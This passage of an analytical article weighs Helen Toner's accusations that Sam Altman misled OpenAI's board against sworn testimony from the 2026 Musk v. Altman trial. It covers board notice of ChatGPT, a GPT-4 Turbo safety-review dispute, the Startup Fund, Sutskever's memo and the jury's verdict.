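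The evaluation marked Toner's claim as false and counted it against her, because Graham had already rejected the word "fired" in the Wall Street Journal in December 2023. This is a little harsh, since the same article reported that the firm's leaders had asked Altman to resign, and the Washington Post had reported much the same a month earlier, citing three anonymous sources. Mowshowitz mostly believed Graham, but thought "forced to choose" or "effectively fired" would be reasonable descriptions.

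Toner brought up Y Combinator to show that the trouble with Altman began before OpenAI, so her argument depends more on why he left than on whether he was "fired". If Livingston only wanted a full-time president, the departure is not evidence about Altman's honesty, even if "fired" is accurate.

The reason Altman left Y Combinator was disputed again in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz profiled him in The New Yorker. Their profile, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), reported that several partners had complained to Graham about Altman's behavior by 2018, and that Graham told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham again denied removing Altman over distrust. He remembered saying, more narrowly, that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us" because Altman had told him that all the partners were happy. Graham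 added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. Daring Fireball noted that Graham had still not said he considered Altman honest. Toner's word "fired" is still too strong, but her underlying point has more support than it had in 2024.

Toner's claim about Loopt drew less attention. It appears to come from the same Wall Street Journal article, which also reported that Loopt's board, with support from its investors at Sequoia, kept Altman in charge until the company was sold in 2012.

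## What sworn testimony added in 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, claimed in Musk v. Altman that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. Altman's honesty became an issue because Musk wanted to prove that OpenAI had hidden critical decisions from its nonprofit board, and jurors would have to decide whether to believe Altman, according to Daily Journal.

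Jurors in Oakland watched recorded depositions of Toner, McCauley and Murati, the former chief technology officer. Shivon Zilis, Sutskever and Altman testified in person. Unlike on the podcast or in Geneva, all six could face a perjury charge if they lied, but most of them also had something at stake.

### Notice of ChatGPT

Toner stood by her claim that the board heard nothing beforehand. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she said she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she took the silence as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him.

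A Business Insider report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, gives a different account of how Toner learned of the release. In that account, she first became aware of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts can be true if that director passed the question on to Toner before or after she saw the screenshots. They conflict only over which came first, and neither report prints enough of the deposition to settle that. In both accounts, management did not tell her. But if one director found out from the employee's question, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" was a slight simplification.

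Zilis, who was on the board at the launch and left in March 2023, went further than Toner. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. "Entire board" can't be literally true, since Altman was a member. Her words make more sense as a complaint made after the launch, although Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) linked them to turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release, which would mean that the directors knew about it in advance.

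If she is right, her testimony matters mostly because it bears on how serious Altman's silence was. In 2024, even people who accepted Toner's claim could say that nobody had shown that Altman broke an expectation the board had set. Directors who complained within months of the launch presumably had expected to be told about it. But ChatGPT was hugely popular within a week, and they might not have complained if it had flopped. No email or minutes recording the complaint seem to have emerged at the trial.

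Zilis is also the witness with the closest ties to Musk. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and colleagues noted that Musk's lawyers represented her and that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When she said that reviewing documents had helped her remember messages she had not previously recalled, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." These are good reasons to want a second witness for "extreme concern". However, Zilis had left the board eight months before the firing, so she had no vote of her own to defend, and she sent Altman a kind message afterward.

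*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports further support from McCauley, who testified that Altman failed to inform the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. This wording is useful because it separates the decision from the general talk about release plans that Altman had stressed in Geneva. McCauley and Toner both voted to fire Altman and wrote the Economist article together, so each has an interest in the other being right, but each also knows firsthand whether anyone told her.

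Three of the six outside directors from November 2022 have now testified that the board got no advance notice. The other three, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, do not seem to have addressed it at the trial. The coverage also contains no answer from Altman, Brockman or Sutskever about whether anyone told the directors beforehand. A complete transcript might include one, though the lawyers may not have asked. But OpenAI had every reason to produce a message warning the board if it had one, and there is no sign that it did.

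### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

Toner gave no example in 2024 when she claimed that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Murati testified about a similar incident, saying Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviews models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

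Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". This is much more specific than anything Toner had offered. It leaves some room for an innocent mistake, because Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or repeated a tentative view as a firm one. Murati, who knew both men and had spoken to both, did not read it that way.

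The statement was to an executive, though, and Toner's complaint was about what Altman told the directors. Misleading the chief technology officer about a safety review is arguably as bad, and it would give directors a reason to doubt what Altman told them, but it doesn't prove that he told them anything false. McCauley also testified about the episode. According to a press report reposted by sarkariforms, she said Altman wrongly claimed that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review before a launch in India, but the report doesn't make clear whom he told.

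It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Sutskever had included the incident in a memo to the directors, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. In his October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on the review, but later realized he knew it only second-hand. He had never spoken to Kwon about it.

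Musk's side used testimony from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to try to show how serious the matter was. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model proved safe. That is a sensible standard for an organization with OpenAI's mission. But Piedmont Exedra explained that Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo hoped to prove, and was charging $1,500 an hour. Murati herself said her issue with Altman was about "creating chaos" and not about safety.

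### The attempt to remove Toner

McCauley is the first named source other than Toner for the accusation about Toner's seat. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. McCauley is the best witness to her own intentions, but a weaker one to what Altman told someone else. A sworn account from the director who heard him would be useful, but is missing.

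In his deposition, Sutskever called Toner's October 2023 paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He remembered discussing with Altman whether she should be asked to leave, though not the details, and said he had supported the idea at least at one point. So Altman had not invented the idea that other directors were unhappy with Toner. Wanting a director gone is ordinary boardroom politics, and if Sutskever agreed, Altman had a legitimate case to make. He therefore had less need to lie about McCauley, but that doesn't excuse him if he did.

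Sutskever's answer is also evidence against the simple account that two factions had formed before October, because he was helping Toner remove Altman within weeks of being open to removing her.

### The two executives and the memo

In 2024, neither Sutskever nor Murati publicly backed Toner's account. By the end of the trial, both had criticized Altman under oath. This is probably the largest change in the evidence for Toner's account as a whole.

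Sutskever confirmed he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever said this was his view at the time and that he thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". Toner had given a similar reason for the board's secrecy.

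Accounts differ on who started the process. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever reached out to her with serious concerns, but Sutskever's lawyer had earlier denied that he approached the board. Sutskever said he had been talking to the independent directors when they, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He may have raised the subject without volunteering the memo. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

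The deposition also showed that some of the memo's claims were thinly sourced. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

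A good part of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, which weakens one of the better arguments for the firing. Sutskever worked alongside Altman and could have been an independent check on what the outside directors believed. Because he relied so much on Murati, the directors had less corroboration than the involvement of two senior executives suggested. Sutskever did not withdraw his opinion of Altman, but he said the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

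Murati herself confirmed the substance of the complaints, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, that he undermined her and that he was "not always" candid with her. Yet she had wanted him back, because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and because she thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some reason to welcome Altman's embarrassment. But her criticism is consistent with what she sent Sutskever before she had her own company, and a witness who wanted to hurt Altman would be unlikely to defend his return.

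Sutskever has no obvious motive for helping Musk either. According to the introduction to the published transcript, he assumed OpenAI was paying for his lawyers.

#### What The New Yorker reported

A few weeks before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had described Sutskever's material in The New Yorker as about 70 pages of annotated internal messages, documents and photos, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The difference from 52 pages may come from counting other documents, such as Sutskever's separate memo about Brockman. According to the profile, the dossier accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to directors and executives, particularly about safety. This accusation is closer to Toner's original claim than Murati's incident is, but it isn't proof.

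The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI never released a written report of the WilmerHale review, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new directors received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputed this. The new board had vouched for Altman based partly on the review, so if directors who joined later did not get a full briefing, their support for him is weaker evidence of what WilmerHale found. The lack of a full briefing wouldn't matter in the same way for Taylor and Summers, who had overseen the inquiry.

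When Molo tried to question Altman about Farrow and Marantz's magazine profile, OpenAI's lawyer objected and the judge agreed, so jurors learned only that the article existed, according to iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026). They could consider Sutskever's testimony but not the profile's findings.

### The Startup Fund

OpenAI's April 2025 answer to Musk's suit lists eleven Startup Fund entities among the defendants (OpenAI, 2025), but the fund took up little of the reported testimony. Altman addressed it on May 12, under questioning by his own lawyer. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported him saying that he never received any money from the fund and had "temporarily held the gp position", that of the general partner, who controls a fund. He said he held it because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving the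 role to anyone with equity would have had bad tax consequences.

OpenAI had earlier described the arrangement as temporary, and this adds a reason for it. The tax explanation is plausible, and nobody at the trial seems to have contradicted it. The word "temporarily" is generous, because the fund stayed in Altman's name until 2024 and was still his when the board fired him.

None of this resolves Toner's complaint that Altman did not tell the board, because an innocent reason for owning the fund does not show that he disclosed it. If anything, a routine tax reason would have been easy to give the directors. McCauley testified more generally that directors were concerned about Altman not disclosing potential conflicts of interest, but the reports don't connect her remark to the fund.

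The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman testified he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from decisions where appropriate. Zilis's testimony supports him in one case. She said she was uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, but that both men had told the board about their investments.

Altman also confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo used this to attack Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in the company. That statement could be accurate about direct ownership and still mislead a listener. The admission also matters to Toner's case, because if Altman told the directors he had "no financial interest", that was untrue. There is still no record of his exact words to them.

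### Altman's account

Altman gave his fullest public answer to the prior board on May 12. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt badly about the "misunderstandings". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he added "a breakdown of trust", which is close to WilmerHale's wording.

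This denies intent, which his answer in Geneva had not done explicitly. The denial is compatible with most of what the witnesses against him described. A chief executive who is busy, or who thinks the matter unimportant, can fail to tell directors about ChatGPT or a venture fund without trying to deceive them. The denial is harder to reconcile with McCauley's account of the attempt to remove Toner or Murati's of the safety review, because both women described false statements rather than omissions.

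Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether Altman agreed with them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. He was again giving a general denial, but this time a lawyer was free to press him. Molo seems to have devoted much of his questioning to Altman's character. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) describes him asking in several ways whether Altman was trustworthy. Altman said that he typically told the truth, though he had told the occasional lie. A narrow question about who told the directors about ChatGPT, and when, would have been less dramatic but more informative.

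When Molo turned to the board's statement that Altman was not consistently candid, Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." He pointed out that the directors asked him the next morning to come back. He has a point about their resolve, since people certain that they cannot trust a chief executive should not reopen the question within a day. But OpenAI was already in turmoil by then, and a board can want someone back because the alternative looks worse. In the reported testimony, Altman did not say what other reason he suspected. His doubt also conflicts with WilmerHale's finding, published by OpenAI, that the announcement gave the board's reasons accurately.

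Altman was more persuasive about how the directors treated him. He testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain. He warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they said it was too late to stop. Murati and Sutskever, neither of whom was defending his honesty, also faulted the process. Without specific charges, Altman could not correct any that were mistaken, and some of the memo's claims badly needed checking.

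Altman had more to lose from the trial than any other witness. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from his job and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion in damages. That is a reason to discount Altman's account of his own motives, but it doesn't support any particular claim against him.

### The verdict

Musk lost on May 18. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was advisory, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

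Because missing a legal deadline defeats a lawsuit whatever its merits, the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been honest with the directors. Their verdict neither clears him nor supports Toner. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled that question, because Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed as a charity. A court could have decided that without determining who told the board about ChatGPT.
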